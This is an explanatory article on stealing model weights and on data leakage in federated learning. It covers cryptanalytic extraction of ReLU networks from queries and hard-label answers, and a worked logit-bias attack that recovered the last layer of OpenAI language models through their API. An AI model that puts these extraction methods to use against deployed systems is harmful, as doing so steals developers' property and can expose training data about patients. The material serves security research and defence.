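# Theft of model weights, and the confidentiality of training data when parties train together without sharing it

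## Who trains, who holds the weights and what can leak

A machine learning model consists of an architecture, which specifies a fixed set of calculations, and weights, or parameters, which are the many numbers used in those calculations. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's answers fit a collection of examples. The architecture and weights together determine how the model behaves. Anyone who holds both can run, alter and study the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

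Developers often keep weights secret. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons. Good models are expensive to design and train, and a stolen model helps an attacker fool the original or learn about the people in its training data. Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, or something equivalent to them, without ever receiving them.

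Parties that want to train a model together but hold data too sensitive to share usually use federated learning. Each participant trains on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016. Weight theft and data confidentiality are connected here, because ordinary federated learning gives every participant the weights, and weights can reveal the data used to train them.

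Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want to train a single model to diagnose chest X-rays. A has 6,000 scans with known diagnoses, B has 3,000 and C has 1,000. They do not trust one another with patient records, and they do not trust the technology company that would run the server. Pooling the scans in one place would be simpler, but *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) lists obstacles to this, including a long series of legal agreements, the cost of central storage, and a single point of failure that would expose everyone. If each hospital works alone, however, it may not have enough patients to study a rare disease. Even for cancer as a whole, California, the state with the most new cases, had only about a tenth of the over 2 million in the United States in 2025.

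Hospitals already train models this way. Fred Hutch Cancer Center, Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins formed the Cancer AI Alliance, and Fred Hutch (2026) describes the procedure for one of the alliance's eight pilot projects. Each center trains the model on roughly 70% of its records, stripped of identifying details, and sends the weights to a central location. The merged model then goes back to each center, which later tests it on the remaining 30% of its records. Dana-Farber says the combined data cover more than a million patients.

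### Layers, logits and gradients

The hospitals' model would be a neural network, which calculates in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers $a$ (for the first layer, the brightness of each pixel in the scan), multiplies it by a table of weights $A$, adds a list of further learned numbers $B$, the biases, and applies a simple fixed function $g$ to each result:

$$f(a) = g(Aa + B)$$

A common choice for $g$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Each entry in a layer's output comes from one neuron. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3. On inputs 4 and 1 it computes 8 − 1 − 3 = 4 and outputs 4. On inputs 1 and 1 it computes 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, so it outputs 0. The neuron outputs 0 on one side of a boundary, and its output changes linearly with the inputs on the other side.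 The function a ReLU network computes is therefore made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and the positions of the creases depend on the weights.

The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 2 for pneumonia, 1 for a tumor and 0 for a healthy lung become about 67%, 24% and 9%. A diagnostic service might return all of these numbers or only the word "pneumonia". Returning only the word, which is called hard-label access, gives an attacker far less information.

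The loss measures how wrong the model is on given examples. The gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how the loss changes when that weight increases slightly. Training subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights to lower the loss, and a setting called the learning rate, $\eta$, fixes the size of this step. Because the gradient depends only on the current weights and the examples, someone who knows the weights and sees the gradient has evidence about the examples.

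### One round of federated learning

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps. For the hospitals they look like this:

1. The server picks the participants for the round. With only three hospitals, it would normally pick all of them.
2. Each hospital downloads the current weights and the training program.
3. Each hospital runs the program on its own scans and obtains an update.
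4. The server collects the updates and combines them.
5. The server changes the joint model accordingly, and the next round begins.

What a hospital sends in the fourth step depends on the variant. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the work that introduced federated learning, define two. In FedSGD, hospital $k$ treats all its $n_k$ scans as a single batch, computes one gradient $g_k$ at the current weights $w_t$ and sends it. The server averages the gradients in proportion to the number of scans, out of $n$ in all, and takes one step:

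$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

In FedAvg, each hospital takes many such steps on its own before it sends anything. It splits its scans into small batches, changes its copy of the weights after each batch, goes through the whole collection several times and returns the changed weights $w^k_{t+1}$. The server averages those:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

With batches of 50 and five passes through the data, hospital A takes 5 × 6,000 / 50 = 600 steps per round, compared with one under FedSGD. The extra steps are meant to reduce communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with FedAvg than with FedSGD. FedAvg remains the standard starting point in medical work. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* applies it across 21 hospitals.

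The choice between FedSGD and FedAvg also affects confidentiality. Under FedSGD, the company running the server gets an exact gradient. If a hospital instead sends its weights after only one step, the company can still recover the gradient by dividing the difference between the old and new weights by the learning rate. After 600 steps, that difference combines the effects of many batches. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *SoK*, a review of attacks on shared gradients, that reconstructing the examples becomes much harder as the number of local steps grows. Much of the earlier research assumed one batch and one step, so its results do not apply directly to hospitals that use FedAvg.

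Suppose one weight is 0.50 when the round starts, and hospitals A, B and C return 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. The new value is their weighted average, 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.51. The company sees all three returned values. Hospital A sees only the 0.51, but it knows that it contributed 0.24, so it can work out that B and C together contributed 0.27. If A and B share their values and know how many scans each hospital has, they can calculate C's 0.90 exactly. Averaging hides very little from the other contributors when there are only three hospitals, though it hides each contributor fairly well among thousands of phones.

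The design gives each hospital the current weights because a hospital cannot compute a useful gradient without them, and because averaging works badly unless everyone starts from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point with pairs of small networks for recognizing handwritten digits, each trained on 600 examples of its own. The average of two networks was a bad model if they had started from different random weights, but if they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Some methods of joint training keep the weights from participants, but they involve dividing the model, encrypting it or shielding it in hardware, which changes the method considerably.

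### The adversaries

An outside user, such as a clinic that pays to send scans to the finished model and get diagnoses back, has no part in the training. It can only submit inputs of its choice and record the answers, unless the hospitals install the model on the clinic's own devices. In that case, Kairouz and colleagues assume that a person with full control of the device can read the weights directly.

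A participant is one of the hospitals, or someone who has broken into its systems. It sees the joint weights in every round it joins. Kairouz and colleagues say that 2 to 100 participants is typical when organizations train together. These organizations can take part in every round, so hospital A could keep a complete history of the model. A phone in a consumer app will likely join only once. A participant can also send false updates to spoil or steer the result.

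The literature distinguishes two ways the company running the server could act in bad faith. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies everything that passes through it. The hospitals cannot detect this, because nothing unusual happens. A malicious server departs from the protocol. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, mentions changing the weights or the architecture that participants receive. The company could send hospital C a model designed to make C's update reveal more about its scans. Du and colleagues consider this threat unrealistic, arguing that participants could easily notice the tampering. That holds only if someone at the hospital inspects the incoming model, and the ordinary protocol does not include an inspection.

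One of the participating sites can host the server instead of an outside company, according to *Federated learning frameworks*, a review of software for biomedical research. If hospital A hosted it, A would see the separate updates from B and C as well as the average.

The last party is the owner of the hardware, who may be neither a hospital nor the company. If the company rents its server from a cloud provider, an administrator there with full control of the machine can potentially read anything in its memory. The exposure is worse if a hospital rents the computers it trains on, because those hold the scans themselves. Whoever has the machine can also take physical measurements, such as its power use or radio emissions, that a remote attacker cannot.

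### What can leak about the data

The scans never leave the hospitals, and McMahan and colleagues point out that an update cannot contain more information than the data it came from and usually contains much less. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) goes further, stating that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", though it also lists leakage from gradients among the threats. The founding paper already contained a counterexample. If a model takes text as a list of which words occur, the gradient is zero for every absent word, so the nonzero entries show exactly which words the user typed. Kairouz and colleagues conclude that the basic method offers no formal guarantee of privacy, and Ellrott and colleagues tell hospitals that it is "not a privacy panacea".

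NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes several kinds of leak, and three of them matter most here. In reconstruction, an attacker recovers the training data itself, such as a recognizable X-ray of one of C's patients. Reconstruction from an update is called gradient inversion. Sometimes the finished weights are enough, and NIST cites work that rebuilt training examples from the parameters of small classifiers.

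Membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to find out whether a particular record, already in the attacker's hands, was in the training data. Training lowers the loss on the examples used, so in one simple test an unusually low loss on the record suggests that it was among them. This can do harm when membership is itself revealing, as in a study of patients with a rare disease. What an attacker can learn also depends on what it has access to. Hospital A, testing a record that is not its own against the joint weights, could at best learn that the patient had been at B or C. The company, which has the separate updates, might be able to tell which.

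In property inference, the attacker estimates a property of the training data as a whole, such as the fraction of records that come from people with a certain sensitive attribute. This can harm a hospital even if no patient can be identified, because the hospital may not want a competitor to know the make-up of its patient population.

### Three grades of copied model

An outsider can try to copy a model more or less closely. The most ambitious goal is to recover the exact weights, but Jagielski and colleagues explain that this is impossible from the model's answers alone, because many different sets of weights produce identical answers. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias that feed a ReLU neuron, while halving the weights that carry its output onward, leaves the network's answers unchanged. Changing the order of the neurons in a layer makes no difference either.

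The attacker can still try to extract a functionally equivalent model, one that matches the original's answers on essentially every input, including inputs no patient would produce. For most purposes, this is as good as the original. Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent, when both sets of weights are known, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. NIST reports this result slightly differently, as a proof that extracting a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard. For extraction, Jagielski and colleagues proved that certain specially built networks require a number of queries that grows exponentially with their width. Ordinary networks may not need so many, and the same paper describes extracting a functionally equivalent copy of a two-layer network.

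A model of similar ability is easier to get. Jagielski and colleagues split this grade according to whether the copy reproduces the original's mistakes (fidelity) or is merely right about as often (task accuracy). Two models that are each correct on 90% of scans may disagree on as many as 20% of them. Task accuracy is enough for a thief who wants a free diagnostic tool, but an attacker who wants to rehearse an attack on the hospitals' model needs fidelity.

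A participant in ordinary federated learning needs none of this effort, because it receives the exact weights by design. Only a contract, if it has signed one, prevents hospital A from selling the weights or running membership tests on them. This is why Ellrott and colleagues want agreements on model weights and intellectual property in place before training starts. The table assumes the basic method, with no added protection.

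| Adversary | Access to the weights | What else it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user of the finished model | None, if the model stays on the hospitals' machines | Answers to inputs of its choice, with or without scores |
| Participant (hospital A) | Exact joint weights, in every round it joins | Its own scans; the combined effect of B and C |
| Honest-but-curious server | Exact joint weights, in every round | Each hospital's separate gradient or changed weights |
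| Malicious server | Exact joint weights, which it can alter before sending them out | Each hospital's separate update, including updates computed on altered weights |
| Owner of the server's hardware | Exact joint weights, read from memory | Everything the server receives, plus physical signals from the machine |
| Owner of the hardware on which one hospital trains | Exact joint weights, read from memory | That hospital's scans, plus physical signals from the machine |

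## Recovering a network's weights exactly from its answers

If the hospitals' model is a small ReLU network, an outside user may be able to calculate a functionally equivalent copy from its answers alone, using methods for breaking ciphers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated copying a network and breaking a cipher as the same problem. A block cipher scrambles a message by alternating linear steps that depend on a secret key with fixed nonlinear steps, much as a ReLU network alternates linear steps that depend on secret weights with the fixed ReLU function. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs. Nobody designs neural networks to withstand such an attacker, so the three researchers thought it would be "deeply surprising" if they did.

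A ReLU network is in one respect easier to attack than a cipher, whose output changes beyond recognition when its input changes slightly. A tiny change to the network's input almost always changes its output in proportion, and the attacker looks for the inputs where that proportion changes.

### What one neuron gives away

Take a network with two inputs, one output and a single ReLU neuron:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2 - 1)$$

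The attacker can ask for $f$ at any point but does not know the numbers in the formula. Where $3x_1 - x_2 - 1$ is negative, the neuron is off and $f = x_1$, so the slopes in the $x_1$ and $x_2$ directions are (1, 0). Where that expression is positive, $f = 7x_1 - 2x_2 - 2$ and the slopes are (7, −2). The slope jumps by (6, −2) across the line $3x_1 - x_2 = 1$. Every input on that line is a critical point of the neuron, where it is just switching on. The jump equals 2 × (3, −1), the neuron's output weight multiplied by its input weights.

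To find a critical point, the attacker can hold $x_2$ at 0 and measure the output and slope at two values of $x_1$. At $x_1 = 0$ the output is 0 and the slope is 1. At $x_1 = 1$ the output is 5 and the slope is 7. The straight lines with these outputs and slopes meet at $x_1 = 1/3$, where both give an output of 1/3. The attacker then queries that point. If the answer is 1/3, as it is here, there is probably only one critical point between the two starting points. Any other answer suggests there are several, and the attacker repeats the search on shorter intervals.

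At the critical point $x$, the attacker takes a small step $\epsilon$ in some direction $\Delta$, takes the same step backwards, and computes

$$f(x + \epsilon\Delta) + f(x - \epsilon\Delta) - 2f(x)$$

The straight parts of the function cancel, leaving only the neuron's effect. A step along $x_1$ gives $6\epsilon$ and a step along $x_2$ gives $2\epsilon$, so the magnitudes of the weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. A diagonal step along both inputs would give $8\epsilon$ if the weights had the same sign. It gives $4\epsilon$, so they have opposite signs and the ratio is 3 to −1. With weights 3 and −1, the neuron's input is zero at the critical point (1/3, 0) only if the bias is −1.

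No query can reveal the scale of a neuron's weights. A neuron with input weights of 6 and −2, a bias of −2 and an output weight of 1 gives the same answers everywhere as one with input weights of 3 and −1, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 2, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every positive $a$.

The overall sign is also missing, and that is a more serious gap. For any number $z$,

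$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) + z$$

Applied to the example, this gives

$$f = 7x_1 - 2x_2 - 2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_1 + x_2 + 1)$$

The neuron in this version has the opposite weights and is on exactly where the original is off, but the crease is in the same place and the slope changes there by the same amount, so measurements at the crease fit both versions. In this small example, both versions are also correct everywhere, because the formula has a linear part outside the neuron that can absorb the extra $z$. In an ordinary layered network, every signal passes through neurons, so the other neurons in the layer would have to supply the extra term. They generally cannot, so choosing the wrong sign produces an incorrect network.

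Cryptographers call a neuron's weights, up to scale and sign, its signature. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) write it as a vector of length 1 whose first nonzero entry is positive, which is about (0.95, −0.32) here. They also use information that earlier attacks discarded. A classifier with ten logits has ten slopes, and when one neuron switches, all ten jump by multiples of its signature, so each query yields ten noisy measurements of that signature. Combining them made the estimates more accurate, most clearly when the network computed with 32-bit numbers.

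### Working through the layers

If the network has many neurons in many layers, the attacker recovers the first hidden layer completely, then the second, and so on towards the output. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail.

The attacker first searches for critical points along random lines through the input space, which finds points from all layers mixed together. In the first layer, a neuron's crease is one flat sheet, and every critical point on it gives the same signature, so the attacker can group the points by signature. A deeper neuron receives inputs that have already passed through ReLUs, so its crease bends wherever it crosses the crease of a neuron in an earlier layer.

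ReLUs in earlier layers also make weights harder to recover. An earlier neuron that is off at a critical point sends nothing forward, so the attacker can't learn the weight on its output from that point. Suppose a second-layer neuron has four inputs, and one critical point gives (2, −4, ?, 6) while another gives (1, −2, 5, ?). The first two entries are in the same ratio at both points, so the attacker concludes that the points belong to one neuron and merges them into (1, −2, 5, 3). If entries are still missing, the attacker follows the crease into regions where other earlier neurons are on.

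The attacker next recovers the signs with a method called the neuron wiggle, moving the input slightly in the direction that changes the neuron most, first to one side of the crease and then to the other. The change reaches the output only on the side where the neuron is on, because the ReLU blocks it on the other. Other neurons also respond to the movement, which makes the two sides harder to compare, so the attacker repeats the test at many critical points and takes a vote.

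The attacker then knows the layer's weights and biases, up to scale and the order of the neurons. They can therefore calculate what enters the next layer for any query, and repeat the process on that layer. The output layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can find its weights by solving linear equations using answers already collected.

### From three hidden layers to eight

Jagielski and colleagues had extracted a network with one hidden layer before the cryptanalytic work began. According to Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, their 2020 attack was $2^{20}$ (about a million) times more precise than that earlier one and needed a hundredth of the queries. Its largest target had about 100,000 parameters and recognized handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. The extraction took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. But the researchers found the signs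 largely by trying combinations, and the number of combinations doubles with each neuron added to a layer. A layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ combinations, far too many for any computer to try.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed that obstacle in 2024 with the neuron wiggle and a related method. Both run in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each one. They recovered the signs of a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million parameters. However, they started from correct signatures instead of recovering them from queries. When Foerster and colleagues ran the two steps together later that year, the signature step failed beyond the third hidden layer. On the fourth layer of one network, they had recovered 6 of 16 neurons after 36 hours.

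Liu and colleagues found that this happens because one critical point may not give enough information to determine a neuron's weights. If only two neurons are on in the first layer, for example, everything deeper in the network depends on two numbers, which are too few to determine three unknown weights. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique answer. Two points on the same neuron's crease constrain its weights differently, so the researchers combined points in pairs and could then use at least 90% of them. They also found that critical points from deeper layers can be mistaken for those of a neuron in the layer under attack. They filtered these out by checking whether a crease bends in places that the layers recovered so far do not account for.

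With these repairs, they carried out the first polynomial-time attack that goes all the way from queries to a finished copy. The hardest network they copied had eight hidden layers of eight neurons each and classified small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The attack took about 19.5 hours on a desktop processor and roughly 930 million queries. On 73% of the input space, the copy's relative error was at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴.

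The copy contained 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output. That figure is much higher than the 73% because the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, holds 24,576 of the network's roughly 25,000 weights, while a single missing weight in a later layer can spoil the answers over a large region. This method cannot recover some of the missing weights, however many queries the attacker makes, because the two neurons that each one connects are never both on along the crease where the attacker has to measure. The 73% also refers to a box in which every input value runs from −1,000 to 1,000. Photographs occupy a tiny part of that box, so the figure is little guide to how the copy would do on them.

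The attack failed on a wider network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. In the seventh layer, it recovered only 12 of 16 signatures, and those were too imprecise for it to continue. Rounding errors carry over from each layer to the next, and Liu and colleagues identify them as the main limit on the complete attack.

### When the service returns only a label

Many services return a label without scores. Suppose one computes the same $f$ as before but returns only a label: "low" when $f$ is below 2, "medium" when it is between 2 and 5, and "high" when it is above 5. At almost every input, a small step leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker cannot measure slopes. The attacker can still find the decision boundaries, where the label changes, by taking two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the distance between them.

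The boundary between "low" and "medium" follows the line $x_1 = 2$ where the neuron is off and the line $7x_1 - 2x_2 = 4$ where it is on. The two lines meet at (2, 5), so the boundary bends there. That point lies on the neuron's crease, since 3 × 2 − 5 − 1 = 0. The boundary between "medium" and "high" also bends on the crease, at (5, 14). The line through the two bends is $x_2 = 3x_1 - 1$, which is the whole crease, and it gives the ratio of the neuron's weights, 3 to −1, without using any scores.

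In the literature, the crease is called an activation boundary, and a point where it meets a decision boundary is called an intersection point or dual point. With 784 inputs instead of two, one bend determines only part of a crease, so the attacker has to combine several bends from the same neuron.

Yi Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2024, but it took exponential time, and their test networks had at most four neurons. Later that year, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues announced an attack that needs polynomial time and polynomially many queries, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). They reported extracting a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. To find a neuron's sign, they moved along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and measured how soon a neuron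 in a later layer switched on or off. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the neuron under study is on.

Their experiment on that network was a proof of concept. They read directly from the model some quantities that a real attacker would have to infer from labels. They also did not count the time needed to sort about a million dual points by neuron. They estimated that comparing every pair would have taken weeks.

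*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) made the sorting much faster. The original method runs a slow matrix calculation on every pair of points. The new one computes an approximate signature once for each point and groups two points together if their signatures are nearly parallel, which takes one quick multiplication to check. Sorting 2,000 points took about a minute, compared with about 847 hours for the original method.

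That made it practical to work from labels alone on a modest network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each, where Chen and colleagues recovered every signature in the first two layers and 26 of 64 in the third. For the 935,370-parameter network, they still read gradients from inside the model to find the dual points. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels alone in under 13 hours. Many neurons in a convolutional layer share one small set of weights, so dual points from different neurons all help determine those weights.

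### The dispute over polynomial time

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, objected to the 2024 claim's assumption that the attacker will see every neuron switch, which the attack requires. If $3x_1 - x_2 - 1$ were positive for every input the attacker tried, the example function would look like $7x_1 - 2x_2 - 2$ everywhere, with no crease to find. An attacker who makes $N$ queries will probably never see a neuron switch if it is off on fewer than one input in $N$.

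Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that was on most often and the one that was off most often. The chance of seeing these neurons switch fell exponentially with depth. The attack found a neuron's intersection points at a rate proportional to how often the neuron switched, so the number of queries needed also grows exponentially with depth.

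A neuron that is always off does not affect the attack, because it contributes nothing to the output. A neuron that is always on feeds the next layer, so an attacker who misses it miscalculates the signatures there. Collecting more intersection points reduced this error only to a limited extent. Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged that their attack can fail in extreme situations, but considered these unlikely in normally trained networks. The 20-layer experiments are good evidence against this view for deep networks, but they do not show that shallow networks have the same problem.

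Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy they call cross-layer extraction. A ReLU that is always on leaves its input unchanged, so the neuron acts as a linear step and its weights merge with those of the next layer. The attacker can measure the merged weights at the creases of neurons in the next layer. The resulting copy may differ from the original on the rare inputs that would have switched the neuron off. Whether extraction takes polynomial time therefore depends partly on the goal. Recovering every neuron of a deep trained network can take exponentially many queries, or be impossible, while a copy that agrees on all but a tiny fraction of inputs may take far fewer.

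In September 2026 the same researchers demonstrated a complete attack from labels alone in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). They attacked four networks with hidden layers of 16 neurons. Two had four hidden layers and two had six, and one of each size was trained on MNIST and the other on Fashion-MNIST. Carlini and colleagues had by then added a complete attack to their own paper, but its target was an untrained network built for the purpose, with weights at right angles to one another.

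The new attack can find signs without making new queries. In the example, the slope is (1, 0) where the neuron is off and (1, 0) + 2 × (3, −1) where it is on. The direction of the decision boundary therefore includes a share of the neuron's weights only on the side where the neuron is on. Over many bends, the match between the signature and the boundary's direction varies more on that side, which indicates the sign. With 50 intersection points per neuron and noise-free measurements, this test gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in a larger network, while walking along the boundary gave the right sign for 337.

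Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. These inputs were random noise. A neuron that noise almost never activates might respond to a real picture of a digit, so agreement on pictures could be lower. The attack took about 5 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for each with six. At a thousand queries a second, 106 billion would take more than three years.

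### What the attacks require

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any list of real numbers as input, and is attacking a fully connected ReLU network that computes with high precision, usually 64-bit numbers. The assumption about architecture now matters least, because researchers can often work the architecture out. They had already shown how to find the layer sizes of fully connected networks, and Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did the same for convolutional ones. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so the nonzero entries in its recovered signature show the outline of that patch. The researchers identified the architecture of every network they tested, whether or not it returned scores.

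An attacker is less likely to have a free choice of inputs. The hospitals' service might accept only image files with 256 shades of gray, which would rule out the tiny changes in input that the attacker needs to make around a crease.

The precision of the outputs matters for the same reason. In the example, the output at the critical point is 1/3, and a step of 0.00001 changes it by at most 0.00007. Neighboring 16-bit numbers near 1/3 are about 0.0002 apart, so rounding can erase the change. A larger step would avoid this in a network with one neuron, but in a large network it would cross other creases. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) studies the theft of weights through a chip's power use. It rules out the query attacks for its own targets because they are larger convolutional networks that compute with 16-bit numbers.

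Rounding only a network's answers protects it less than computing with coarse numbers throughout. Hard-label attacks work even when the network returns only a label, the coarsest possible answer, because a network that computes precisely still has a sharply defined decision boundary. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) draws the same conclusion about rounded outputs, but its main target is TraintoDefend, until then the only defense that specialists believed effective against these attacks. The defender trains the network so that its neurons have similar weights, which makes their signatures hard to tell apart. The November 2026 attack gets around this by changing how it groups the measurements.

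The activation function also affects how many neurons can be recovered. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, compared ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, with Leaky ReLU, which only shrinks them, so a neuron never blocks a signal completely. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest test network, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. Because they had access to the network's internals, this shows which design leaks more readily, but not what an outsider could do.

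Language models violate nearly all of these assumptions. Their input is text, split into words and word fragments from a fixed list, so an attacker cannot change it by tiny amounts. Many use smooth activation functions, which have no creases. Their attention layers multiply signals that both depend on the input, so the output is not made of flat pieces. They usually compute with 16-bit or coarser numbers, and they have billions of weights, compared with about 100,000 in the largest network that the 2020 attack copied. Outsiders have recovered only the last layer through a commercial interface. That layer is linear, so recovering it requires no search for creases.

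## Recovering the last layer of a language model through its interface

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit as a candidate for the next position. The last step of that calculation is a single multiplication:

$$z = Wh$$

The hidden state $h$ is a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the prompt. $W$ is the last layer's table of weights, with one row for each token, and $z$ is the list of logits. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while the hidden state has only a few thousand numbers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this difference in size to copy the whole last layer of two commercial OpenAI models. Nobody had extracted exact weights from a deployed language model before.

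### Counting the hidden dimensions

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

One prompt produces the hidden state (2, 1) and the logits (2, 1, 3, 3, 0). Another produces (1, 3) and the logits (1, 3, 4, −1, 5). A third produces (3, 4) and the logits (3, 4, 7, 2, 5). The attacker sees only the logits, but can notice that the third list is the sum of the first two. Every later list will also be a weighted sum of the first two, because $W$ has only two columns. The number of independent lists therefore equals the number of hidden dimensions, however large the vocabulary is.

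In practice, rounding errors keep any answer from being an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the table of answers and measures how far the answers extend along each. For the three answers above, these distances, called singular values, are about 12.6, 4.3 and 0. Rounding would turn the 0 into a small positive number, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop in the list and counts the values before it.

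Carlini and colleagues tested this on six models with published weights and found the right size, or missed it by one, in five of them. For Pythia-1.4B, which has 2,048 hidden dimensions, the drop came after 2,047 values. The team's blog post on *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) attributes the missing dimension to a normalization step inside the model. For the sixth model, GPT-2 Small, the attack found 757 dimensions instead of 768. The researchers traced the difference to the model's hidden states, which effectively use only 757 dimensions.

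The same decomposition yields the last layer, but only in the form $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix. In the example, the table of the first two answers is already $W$ multiplied by the table of the two hidden states. The attacker has the product and neither factor. More queries do not help, because

$$(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh$$

for every invertible $G$. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover $W$ exactly from the logits of a transformer with residual connections, the standard design for language models. Storing weights in 4 or 8 bits might give $W$ away after all, since few of the possible matrices would fit such a coarse grid, but finding the right one is NP-hard in general.

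### Rebuilding logits from five log-probabilities

The researchers knew of no commercial interface that returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use this option to make a model favor or avoid certain words, and the researchers used it to push unlikely tokens into the top five.

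Let $R$ be the likeliest token for some prompt and $i$ any other token. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to token $i$ and reads the log-probabilities $y_R$ and $y_i$. If $S$ is the sum of $e$ raised to each logit after the bias, then

$$y_R = z_R - \log S \qquad\text{and}\qquad y_i = z_i + B - \log S$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $S$, which the attacker does not know:

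$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

In the second answer above, the fifth token has the highest logit, 5, and the fourth has the lowest, −1. With a bias of 10 on the fourth token, the interface would report about −4.03 for the fifth and −0.03 for the fourth. The formula gives −4.03 + 0.03 + 10 = 6, which is the true gap between 5 and −1.

One query can compare four tokens with the reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. The attacker needs more prompts than there are hidden dimensions. The queries recover each logit only relative to $z_R$, but adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An attacker who wants only the hidden size can query slightly more tokens than there are hidden dimensions instead of the whole vocabulary.

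A version of the attack by Carlini and colleagues works even when the interface shows only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more probable, and the size of the change reveals the other token's probability. This version is less precise, recovering about 6 correct bits per logit compared with 23 for the main attack.

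### The attack on OpenAI's models

OpenAI permitted tests on five models and confirmed the recovered sizes. It asked the team not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
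| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, for $16 in total. After they aligned the copies with the true weights to remove the unknown $G$, the typical error was below 0.001. They then deleted the data. In their summary, they estimate that extracting GPT-3.5-turbo's layer would cost under $2,000. That figure matches the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost about four times as much.

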